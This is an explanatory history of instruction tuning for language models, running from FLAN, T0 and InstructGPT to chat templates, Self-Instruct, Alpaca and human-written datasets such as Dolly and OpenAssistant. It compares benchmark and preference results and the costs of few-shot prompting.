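The base model's zero-shot scores are low partly because Wei and colleagues gave it prompts tuned for GPT-3, so its few-shot scores are more informative. With five examples in the prompt, the base model did about as well on French translation and film reviews as FLAN did with none. On these tasks, fine-tuning on *other* tasks helped roughly as much as a handful of examples, which suggests that it mostly let the model use an existing skill without being shown examples. On StoryCloze, however, FLAN did clearly better than the base model even when the base model was given ten examples.

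FLAN gained little on tasks already phrased as completing a text. It beat its base model on only three of seven datasets for commonsense reasoning and for working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues argue that such a task is the same as the pretraining objective, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

Sanh and colleagues tested this explanation on their own model, T0, which they trained on P3 templates. T0 did badly on HellaSwag, which involves choosing how a passage continues. When they removed the instructions from the test prompts, T0's median accuracy rose from 34% to 58%. But the same change made no real difference on Winogrande, a pronoun test, so redundant instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

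T0 is a version of T5, which has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the answer. It has 11 billion weights, less than a tenth of FLAN's. The team held out four kinds of task at once, including entailment, and trained a single model on the rest. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. This test was stricter than FLAN's because the team reported the median score over all templates for each dataset rather than the best score.

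Mishra and colleagues used a much smaller model, BART, which has 140 million weights. They varied what they held out of training and compared BART with GPT-3, which they did not train further. The scores are in ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the output and a reference answer.

| Held out of training | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
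| Two random tasks from each category | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All tasks from one dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| One question-writing task | 20 | 56 | 33 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |

Instructions improved BART's score in every row. But its score for question writing was 56 when similar tasks remained in the training data and only 17 when the whole category was missing. The two rows use different test tasks, so the drop doesn't exactly measure the effect of removing the category. Still, GPT-3 scored 33 on both, which suggests they were similarly difficult. Much of BART's ability seems to have come from training on closely related tasks.

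BART's lead over GPT-3 on the random split also depended on the prompt. The full instructions included examples of wrong answers. Removing these examples raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44, which put GPT-3 ahead.

For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-weight T5 on 757 English tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. They tested it on 119 tasks from categories outside the training data, with a definition and two worked examples in each prompt. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 52.1 for InstructGPT, 45.0 for GPT-3, and 30.2 for untuned T5. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks reached 74.3.

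Crowdworkers who compared outputs with the reference answers ranked the models in almost the same way as ROUGE-L did. This was a useful check because ROUGE-L gives higher scores to answers that match the reference wording, which could favor Tk-Instruct, since it had trained on answers in the same style. The crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference 77% of the time.

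### What the gains depended on

In all these projects, training on more kinds of task helped. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained FLAN on the others, adding one at a time up to seven. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of tasks, up to all 757, raised the score by about the same amount. More examples of the same tasks did not bring similar gains, and 64 per task were enough.

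Wei and colleagues checked whether training on many tasks could explain the gains without the instructions. They trained one model on inputs and outputs alone, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and then tested it with FLAN's usual instructions. They trained another with a tag before each input naming the task and dataset.

| Training input | Test input | Average over four held-out clusters |
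| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Instruction | 55.2 |
| No instruction | Instruction | 37.3 |
| Tag | Instruction | 46.6 |
| Tag | Tag | 47.0 |

The model trained on bare inputs had never seen an instruction before the test, so its low score is expected. The last row is a fairer comparison because the inputs had the same form in training and testing, but its score is still eight points below FLAN's. Mishra and colleagues got a similar result with BART. Training on more tasks improved its performance on new ones only if it received the instructions.

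The groups disagreed about whether each dataset needs many templates. Going from one template per dataset to ten made almost no difference to FLAN's performance, and none once there were four datasets per cluster. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten so that the model wouldn't overfit to one wording. For T0, going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, and on 7 of them the results varied less with the wording of the test prompt. Sanh and colleagues suggested that the findings differed because P3's templates are more varied than FLAN's, but they did not test this.

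The evidence for reversed tasks is stronger. They helped T0 on 9 of the 11 datasets. In 2022 Google assembled a larger collection of about 1,800 tasks and used it to train the Flan-T5 models. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, retrained the 3-billion-weight version without the reversed tasks. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. The reversed tasks made no difference on the kinds of tasks that were in the training data.

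Examples in the prompt remained useful after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained and tested a version of FLAN on prompts with up to 16 examples, and it scored higher on every held-out cluster than FLAN did without examples. On Natural Questions, the factual question set that had been hard for GPT-3, the average rose from 18.6% to 27.2%. The choice of template also affected the results less.

Longpre and colleagues found that making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot, meaning with examples, considerably improved results on zero-shot prompts, which have none. Adding some zero-shot prompts to the training also improved few-shot results. They had expected a small model to face a trade-off between the two kinds of prompt.

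### Whether small models benefit

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller versions of FLAN, starting at 422 million weights. Fine-tuning improved the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion weights, on held-out tasks, but made the models with 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggested that a small model may use up its whole capacity on the 40 or so training tasks and have none left for learning to follow instructions in general.

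This did not hold for T0, whose 3-billion-weight version improved on held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues suggested that the difference came from their more varied templates and from T5's pretraining, which consisted mostly of filling in missing stretches of text.

*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) later showed that this kind of pretraining isn't necessary. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM, a family of models that had learned by next-token prediction, as FLAN's base model had. Fine-tuning improved even the smallest model, which has 560 million weights, though the improvement grew with model size, as it generally did in FLAN's results.

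The Flan-T5 experiment provides evidence on the capacity explanation. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on random sets of tasks, from 8 up to the whole collection. If the training tasks were using up the small models' capacity, those models' MMLU scores should have started to fall as the number of tasks grew. Only the scores of T5-Small, which has under 100 million weights, did so. T5-Base, with about 250 million, was still improving when it trained on the whole collection. The experiment tests Wei and colleagues' explanation more directly than it tests their finding, because it compares different numbers of tasks rather than models before and after fine-tuning.

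Model capacity did matter for the tasks in the training data. Scores on these tasks peaked when models were trained on around 200 tasks and declined as more were added, but the decline was smaller in larger models.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Wei and colleagues gave their untuned models the completion-style prompts designed for GPT-3, because those models did poorly with instructions. The T0 and BLOOM teams gave the untuned model the same instructions as the fine-tuned one. Even the largest untuned BLOOM model scored close to chance this way, which is easier to improve on than the score of a base model with a suitable prompt. Nobody in these projects ran both baselines on the same small models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

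### Other languages

FLAN, T0 and Flan-T5 trained mostly on English. Muennighoff and colleagues extended P3 to 46 languages and used it to fine-tune BLOOM models of up to 176 billion weights, which they named BLOOMZ. They also fine-tuned a version on the English data alone, and it scored over 50% higher than BLOOM at choosing the right ending for a sentence in other languages. BLOOM's pretraining had included those languages, so fine-tuning on English requests was enough to make it more useful in them. Fine-tuning on the multilingual data improved results further, including on English tasks.

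BLOOMZ improved on entailment even in languages that the team had never deliberately included in the pretraining text. Thai, one of these languages, made up about 0.006% of a sample of that text, or about 20 million tokens if the whole corpus has a similar share.

The ability to follow instructions transferred less well to other languages. Most of BLOOMZ's training examples paired text in another language with an English instruction. On entailment in many languages, it scored 53% with English instructions and 40% with human translations of them. Training on machine-translated instructions raised the score with human-translated instructions to 44% but lowered the score with English ones to 49%.

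### What held-out clusters can and cannot show

If a model does well on entailment without being fine-tuned on any entailment datasets, it cannot have learned the task from labelled examples in the fine-tuning data, which is evidence of transfer between tasks. How far the transfer reaches depends on how different the held-out tasks are from the training tasks, and the boundaries between task clusters are not sharp.

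One of FLAN's templates for BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset, gives a passage and asks a yes-or-no question beginning "Can we conclude that". A copy of FLAN with entailment held out could therefore still be trained on something very close to entailment. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge similar overlaps in their own data, where question-answering datasets may contain entailment or pronoun questions. They also kept paraphrase detection in T0's training data while testing on entailment, whereas Wei and colleagues removed it. Sanh and colleagues argued that paraphrase requires two sentences to imply each other, and that earlier researchers had found that training on one paraphrase dataset hurt performance on one entailment dataset.

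The held-out tasks may not have been new to the base models either, because pretraining text contains examples of many tasks. Wei and colleagues looked for test examples in the pretraining text and found no sign that overlap had inflated FLAN's results much. This rules out most copying of test items, but the base model may still have learned the same kinds of task from other examples in its pretraining text.

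A bigger limitation is that training and test instructions usually came from the same project and had the same style. The models' ability to follow one kind of instruction only partly carried over to other kinds. On the long definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, T0 scored 32.3, barely above its untuned base model's 30.2, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar style was the reason. Conversely, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct did much worse on P3-style prompts than a model of the same size that they had trained on such prompts. Even within one collection, a model trained only on definitions scored 45 when the test prompt contained a definition and 31 when it contained one worked example instead.

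The tasks were also a narrow sample of what people might request, because they came from research benchmarks with mostly short answers that a program can score. FLAN failed to return the second word of a sentence, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. Benchmark scores could not show how well such training would serve ordinary users, who want emails, stories and advice. OpenAI tested this in 2022 by training GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and giving it prompts from OpenAI customers.

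## 2022: Human demonstrations and the move away from examples in the prompt

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers send prompts to the model from their own programs. Many customers wanted new text, such as advertisements, stories and replies to emails, which the public datasets hardly covered. Ouyang and colleagues therefore paid people to write demonstrations, which are good responses to requests like these, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

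### Writing the demonstrations

The team needed prompts that read like instructions, but customers rarely sent these to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly. Contractors had to write the first ones. OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test. They wrote three kinds of prompt:

- Plain prompts could be for any task the contractor thought of, as long as the tasks varied.
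- Few-shot prompts had an instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", and several pairs of a query and its response.
- User-based prompts covered uses that customers had described when they applied for access to the API.

The team could turn a few-shot prompt with K pairs into K training examples. In each one, a different pair came last, with its response as the target, and the other K − 1 pairs came before it as worked examples.

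In January 2021, OpenAI gave some customers a first model trained on this data. They sent it instructions, and OpenAI collected prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI notified Playground users that it might train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information, took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and put no customer's prompts in both the training and test sets.

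Contractors also wrote responses to the customers' prompts. They had to work out what the user wanted, even when a prompt gave only examples or the opening of a story, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

The final training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. The number of distinct tasks was smaller, because the team made several training examples from a single few-shot instruction. The median prompt was 324 tokens long for contractors and 67 for customers, which is consistent with many of the contractors' prompts containing worked examples. The model therefore learned partly from prompts with examples, even though it made such examples less necessary. The demonstrations were mostly short, with a median of 18 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 39 for the customers'.

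OpenAI trained on this set for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after the first epoch, which is normally a sign to stop, but people preferred the outputs of models that had trained for longer. A likely reason is that the loss measures how much probability the model gives to one contractor's exact words. A request for a story about a wise frog has many good answers, so a model can become less likely to write the contractor's version while getting better at writing stories on request.

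### What people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues treated the supervised model, which had trained only on demonstrations, as a baseline. The full method, which produced InstructGPT, had two more steps. First, contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to give higher scores to the outputs the contractors ranked higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model's weights to raise its outputs' scores. During this step, a penalty kept the language model close to the supervised model, and the team mixed in some ordinary pretraining text.

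The team also tried to make GPT-3 follow instructions without changing its weights. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a suitable few-shot prefix, a block of text to put before every request. They kept the prefix whose outputs the reward model scored highest.

Contractors then compared outputs on prompts from customers who were not in the training data. From worst to best, the order was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the supervised model and InstructGPT. Size mattered much less than training, and contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The table gives direct comparisons between 175-billion-weight models, including two that the team fine-tuned on the public datasets behind FLAN and T0. The figures in the last two rows assume no ties.

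| Preferred model | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | Supervised model | 73 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79 ± 4% |
| Supervised model | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 70 ± 2% |
| Supervised model | GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 73 ± 2% |

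InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The contractors were judging on behalf of customers, and pairs of them agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time. They had also helped to produce the training data, so they might have favoured a model that had learned their taste. The team checked this with a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data, and this group's preferences were much the same.

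A more serious problem is that the test prompts came from users of an early InstructGPT model, who had written them for that model. GPT-3 users write differently. For example, one illustrative GPT-3 prompt that Ouyang and colleagues published is "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3.", which GPT-3 only has to continue. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

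This check rules out the simplest objection, that GPT-3 lost only because people were giving it instructions. But all the prompts came from the Playground, where people try things out, and none came from finished products, whose developers might have spent weeks refining a prompt for one task. The 71% figure is similarly limited because it compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 using a single prefix for all requests, whereas few-shot prompting normally uses examples of the task at hand.

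### Why the public datasets did worse

On a seven-point quality scale, GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from the FLAN or T0 data scored higher than plain GPT-3. For these customers, the fine-tuning helped only about as much as adding the prefix, a well-chosen piece of text, to the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues explained this by the kinds of requests that customers made. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts into ten categories:

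| Kind of request | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

About 57% of the requests were for text generation and brainstorming, which public datasets rarely include. About 18% were for classification and question answering, which make up much of those datasets. The team also thought that the inputs in public datasets had too little variety.

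The supervised model won 70% of its comparisons with the model tuned on FLAN data, and this advantage must have come mostly from what its training data contained. Both models started from GPT-3 and trained on fixed target outputs, without reinforcement learning. A shortage of data does not explain the difference, since the FLAN model had seen about 70 times as many different examples and its reward score had stopped rising less than halfway through training.

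It is less clear that the mix of tasks explains the result. The demonstrations also differed from the public datasets in who wrote the answers and in how closely the prompts resembled the test prompts. The percentages in the table describe the customers' prompts in the reward model's data, while contractors wrote nearly nine tenths of the supervised model's prompts. Comparing the models on classification requests alone would help separate these explanations. If the mix of tasks fully explains the result, the FLAN model should do about as well as the supervised model on those requests.

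### What demonstrations achieved without reinforcement learning

The most quoted figures, 85% and 71%, are for the full method. The main evidence for demonstrations alone is that contractors ranked the supervised model above GPT-3 with the prefix. That lead looks small in the table above, where InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with the supervised model and 71% of those with the prefixed GPT-3. Similar results against InstructGPT don't prove that the two models would be close in a direct comparison, because they may have lost for different reasons. Still, demonstrations probably gave a much smaller gain over a good prefix than over plain GPT-3.

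The team also started reinforcement learning from another copy, rather than from the supervised model itself, and trained that copy for only two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The 73% therefore compares two finished models and does not exactly measure what reinforcement learning added.

Ouyang and colleagues ran eight public tests both with and without examples in the prompt. On all eight, GPT-3 with examples scored higher than the supervised model, which was trained on demonstrations, did without them. The difference was negligible on one test and very large on DROP, the reading test that involves arithmetic, where GPT-3 scored 35.3 with four examples and the supervised model scored 15.8 with none. The supervised model did better on the open-ended requests that customers sent.

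A later experiment on a smaller model separates the stages more clearly. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning based on human preferences. At each stage, crowdworkers compared the model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Share of comparisons won against text-davinci-003 |
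| --- | --- |
| Base model | 6.5% |
| After 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.1% |

Demonstrations accounted for 38 of the 49 points gained. A version trained on all 52,000 available demonstrations did no better, at 40.7%. Reinforcement learning, the last step, may look more valuable than it was, because it made the responses much longer and the crowdworkers tended to prefer long responses. On the other hand, the comparison favors the supervised step, because the fine-tuned model was compared with text-davinci-003, which had written the demonstrations it learned to imitate.

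### From the beta to ChatGPT

InstructGPT had been in beta for more than a year when it became the default on OpenAI's API on 27 January 2022. Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic was already going through it, so many customers had switched while plain GPT-3 was still the default. This is in one respect better evidence of its usefulness than the contractors' ratings, because the customers were choosing a model for their own work.

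The models that customers got differed from those in the paper. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its announcement that it had used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it later described as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Many people had assumed that these models came from reinforcement learning. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, Scale AI draws the same distinction between text-davinci-002, a supervised model from earlier in 2022, and text-davinci-003, which followed in late November and used reinforcement learning.

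For most of 2022, then, supervised training was enough to get customers to switch from a base model. The training data included both human demonstrations and model outputs that people had selected by rating them.

Google moved in the same direction using the public datasets. In October 2022 it introduced Flan-PaLM, a version of its 540-billion-weight model PaLM fine-tuned on the same collection of tasks as Flan-T5.

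On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and described its training in the accompanying post (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues, combined them with the trainers' conversations, and fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series on the result. It then applied reinforcement learning, largely as it had for InstructGPT.

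The conversational form also made examples less necessary because someone who got an unsuitable answer could say what was wrong with it in the next message, without having to work out beforehand which examples would prevent it. The wording of a request still mattered. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

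### The cost of examples

Examples in a prompt also cost money, because the model processes them again in every call. Suppose a company puts ten examples of 150 tokens each before every request. This adds 1,500 tokens per call, or 1.5 billion over a million calls. At $2 per million tokens, the price listed on OpenAI's page for *davinci-002*, a current base model, the examples alone would cost $3,000. They would also have taken up almost three quarters of the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once.

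Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model of GPT-3's size needs about 5 × 10²⁰ operations to process 1.5 billion tokens of examples. That is about 6 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train the 175-billion-weight supervised model. By this estimate, processing one customer's examples over a million calls could take more computing power than the whole supervised stage, which served every customer. This comparison leaves out what OpenAI paid its contractors.

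Prompt caching, which the main providers now offer, can reduce this cost. If many calls begin with exactly the same text, the service can reuse the keys and values it stored for that text, and it usually charges less for those tokens. At a tenth of the normal price, for example, the $3,000 would fall to about $300. The calls have to be close enough together that the stored values haven't expired. The examples also have to come at the start of the prompt and stay the same, so a program that picks different examples for each request gets little benefit. Even with caching, the examples take up room in the prompt, and the model still attends to them when it generates each new token.

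### Where examples still help

Like FLAN, OpenAI's fine-tuned models could still benefit from examples. The next table gives scores for the two 175-billion-weight models from OpenAI's study, with and without examples in the prompt. DROP scores are F1, translation scores are BLEU, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Examples added | Supervised, without → with | InstructGPT, without → with |
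| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 4 | 15.8 → 35.9 | 15.2 → 33.3 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 15 | 57.0 → 70.0 | 66.8 → 76.5 |
| Film review sentiment (SST) | 15 | 90.7 → 93.6 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 15 | 75.3 → 74.1 | 80.7 → 82.0 |
| French to English | 15 | 36.9 → 35.1 | 34.3 → 36.8 |

InstructGPT did better with examples in the prompt on all eight tests that the team ran both with and without them, and the supervised model did better on six. The largest gain was on DROP, where the examples show what form the answer should take. Examples could add little on film reviews, where the instruction already covers almost everything.

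Current advice to developers is similar. IBM's *Zero-shot versus few-shot prompting* recommends a request without examples for general writing, such as a product description or a blog post outline. For specialised tasks it suggests three to five examples, which can show the model a company's own criteria. For instance, an instruction to mark messages as high, medium or low priority doesn't specify what the company considers urgent, and a few marked messages can make that clearer than a definition would.

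For mathematics, the case for examples has weakened. Developers often added worked solutions to GPT-3's prompt so that the model would reason step by step. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Adding worked solutions did not improve the models' reasoning compared with simply asking them to reason step by step. Prompts without examples did consistently well on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may ignore the examples entirely.

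Examples may even reduce the performance of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. One of the best known is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and they advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. One possible reason is that a short worked solution leads the model to imitate it instead of taking a longer approach that works better. DeepSeek-R1 can still do well with examples, and it scored 92.2 on the DROP benchmark with three in the prompt.

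*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), however, reports that prompts that guide a reasoning model's thinking can keep it from rechecking its work too often, in some cases cutting the excess by about 90%. A single worked example gave consistently better results than several. Following DeepSeek's warning is therefore a good default for DeepSeek-R1, but the warning doesn't hold for every reasoning model or kind of prompt.

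The number of examples can also matter a lot in models without this training. *Zero-Shot vs. Few-Shot in Production* (2026), a blog post, summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which accuracy often rose with the first examples and then fell. On a task that involved identifying software security flaws, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 7B fell from 77.9% to 39.9% as the researchers added examples beyond the best number. In code translation, results were usually best with 5 to 25 examples. Gemma 7B is a small model from early 2024, and newer models may be less affected, but developers cannot assume that adding more examples is harmless.

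People who want to prompt in the old way can still use base models, such as OpenAI's davinci-002 (a different model from the fine-tuned text-davinci-002). OpenAI describes its base models as "not trained with instruction following" and recommends other models to most customers.

Customers with a specialised task have also been able to fine-tune a model on their own examples. According to OpenAI's guide, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Frustrations with OpenAI's Documentation*, customers could train on more examples than fit in a prompt and then use shorter prompts, which made calls cheaper and faster. But OpenAI is now closing this service, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. New users can no longer join, and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months. Customers who stay with OpenAI's models will then have to adapt them through the prompt, using instructions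 and, where those are not enough, examples.

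## Since late 2022: How instruction data is written and formatted

OpenAI kept the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT private, so others building assistants needed another source of training data. Language models now generate most of that data, while people write a small share and decide what to keep.

ChatGPT also made conversation the usual form for this data. Before training, a program has to turn each conversation into a single string of text.

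### One conversation as a string

Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. An optional system message comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions, such as a tone to adopt. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages are the responses the model should learn to give.

A chat template is a small program that joins these messages and marks where each one begins and ends. The markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains a common template derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. Here is the string it would produce from a short invented conversation, with special tokens and line breaks described in parentheses:

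> *(message start)* system *(line break)* Answer in one short sentence. *(message end) (line break) (message start)* user *(line break)* Which is bigger, the moon or the sun? *(message end) (line break) (message start)* assistant *(line break)* The sun is bigger. *(message end) (line break) (message start)* user *(line break)* By how much? *(message end) (line break) (message start)* assistant *(line break)* It is about 400 times as wide. *(message end)*

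The second question makes no sense on its own, but the string also contains the first question and its answer, so an example like this trains the model to use earlier turns.

The model learns to produce the token that ends an assistant message just as it learns any other token. When someone uses the finished model, the program gives it a string that, unlike a training string, ends right after the marker and the word "assistant" that open a response. The model continues from there, and the program stops generating when the end token appears.

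Templates have grown as models have gained abilities. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes a template that lists the available tools in the system message. When a long chain of reasoning isn't wanted, the template puts an empty reasoning block before the response, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning.

### When the template doesn't match

Fine-tuning raises the probability of a good answer after one arrangement of markers, and other arrangements may never have appeared in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers, so a prompt formatted for one is wrong for the other.

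*Chat Templates* (2023), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, calls this a "silent error". The program runs normally and the model still answers, but much worse, so the cause is hard to find. To address this, Hugging Face stored each model's template in the same package as its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Smaller mistakes can also cause problems. If the string lacks the marker that opens the assistant's response, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. Building the string and tokenizing it in separate steps can add a second copy of the token that marks the beginning of the text. When a developer writes the first words of a response for the model to finish, the program must not add a new assistant marker after them, because the model would then start another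 response, Raschka explains in *Why prompt templates matter*.

Hugging Face gives no figures for the damage. The choice of template matters little by comparison, as long as developers use it consistently. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained models with five different templates in *Tülu 3*, and the average benchmark scores ranged only from 51.6 to 53.0.

### Self-Instruct: a base model writes its own training data

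In late 2022 the open question was what to put in these strings. Inventing thousands of varied tasks is hard for people, and the tasks they come up with tend to resemble familiar research problems. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the base version of GPT-3 invent them instead:

1. The team wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example of a response.
2. A program put eight instructions in a prompt, six from the seeds and two that GPT-3 had written earlier. GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
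3. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and others, with 31 sorted instructions in the prompt as examples.
4. GPT-3 wrote an input, where the task needed one, and then an output. For classification it wrote the label first and then an input to fit. In the usual order its inputs leaned towards one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
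5. A program removed instructions too similar to existing ones (a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.7 or more) and those that mentioned things like images. It also removed examples that looked broken, such as an output that repeated its input.
6. The remaining tasks joined the pool, and the process started again from step 2.

The method works with a base model because continuing a list of instructions does not require obeying them.

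This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. The instruction, input and output were all valid in 54% of cases.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data anyway. On the 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with only a definition in the prompt, its ROUGE-L score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model. But GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on these tasks before this fine-tuning, in the earlier project, where each prompt also contained two worked examples. Without examples, it mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from learning to answer the prompt and end the answer in the right place.

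This also helps explain how data with so many errors could work. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the bad examples still had the correct format or were partly right. Since GPT-3 wrote the targets, they can hardly have contained much knowledge that it lacked.

The team also wrote 252 new tasks closer to what users might want, such as writing emails, and rated the responses themselves. The fine-tuned GPT-3 came within five percentage points of text-davinci-001 and did much better than versions of GPT-3 trained on the T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. Further data brought little improvement after about 16,000 instructions, but GPT-3 did 10% better when it was trained on improved outputs, all rewritten by text-davinci-003.

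### Alpaca

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford took up that last idea in *Alpaca*. They started from the same 175 seeds but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, they also took several shortcuts: they requested 20 instructions per call, generated only one example per instruction, and gave classification tasks no special treatment.

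The group got 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's responses with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and run by the people who had built Alpaca, and its result looks somewhat high given that a similar model won 40.7% of its comparisons in AlpacaFarm.

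Taori and colleagues reported that the model produced false information more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. They barred commercial use because LLaMA's licence did not allow it and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to build competitors.

### Data written by people

The same terms restricted Databricks, a software company that had trained its first Dolly model on the Alpaca data. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the most common question was whether people could use Dolly commercially, and the answer was "unfortunately 'no'". Databricks therefore held a contest among its roughly 5,000 employees, who wrote 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

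Databricks took the kinds of request from the InstructGPT paper. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ghodsi acknowledged that one company's employees do not represent the world's population. Databricks said the new model was not state of the art but followed instructions surprisingly well given its base model.

OpenAssistant was a much larger effort, with more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes work divided into small tasks. A volunteer might write an opening prompt, reply to someone else's message as the user or the assistant, rate a message, or rank several replies to the same message.

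The result is a set of conversation trees. If a prompt has three replies and each reply has two follow-up questions, those ten messages contain six conversations, one for each path from the prompt to the end of a branch. Developers can use the volunteers' rankings of the replies to train on the best branch.

The released data contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 consist of only an opening prompt, and 10,968 are complete. Volunteers liked writing prompts, so the organisers used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Good answers took longer to write and often required research.

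A points system rewarded replies that other volunteers rated highly, and moderators looked for abuse. A small number of people wrote a large share of the messages, and most are in English or Spanish. Some volunteers may also have used automated tools to write their messages.

Lambert writes that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets as small as 10,000 examples gave the best results. Paid experts wrote one of these sets, No Robots. Large sets written by models now work better for most tasks. Lower cost is an obvious reason for the shift to model-written data, and the models that write the answers have also improved a great deal since Alpaca.

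### Harder instructions and checked answers

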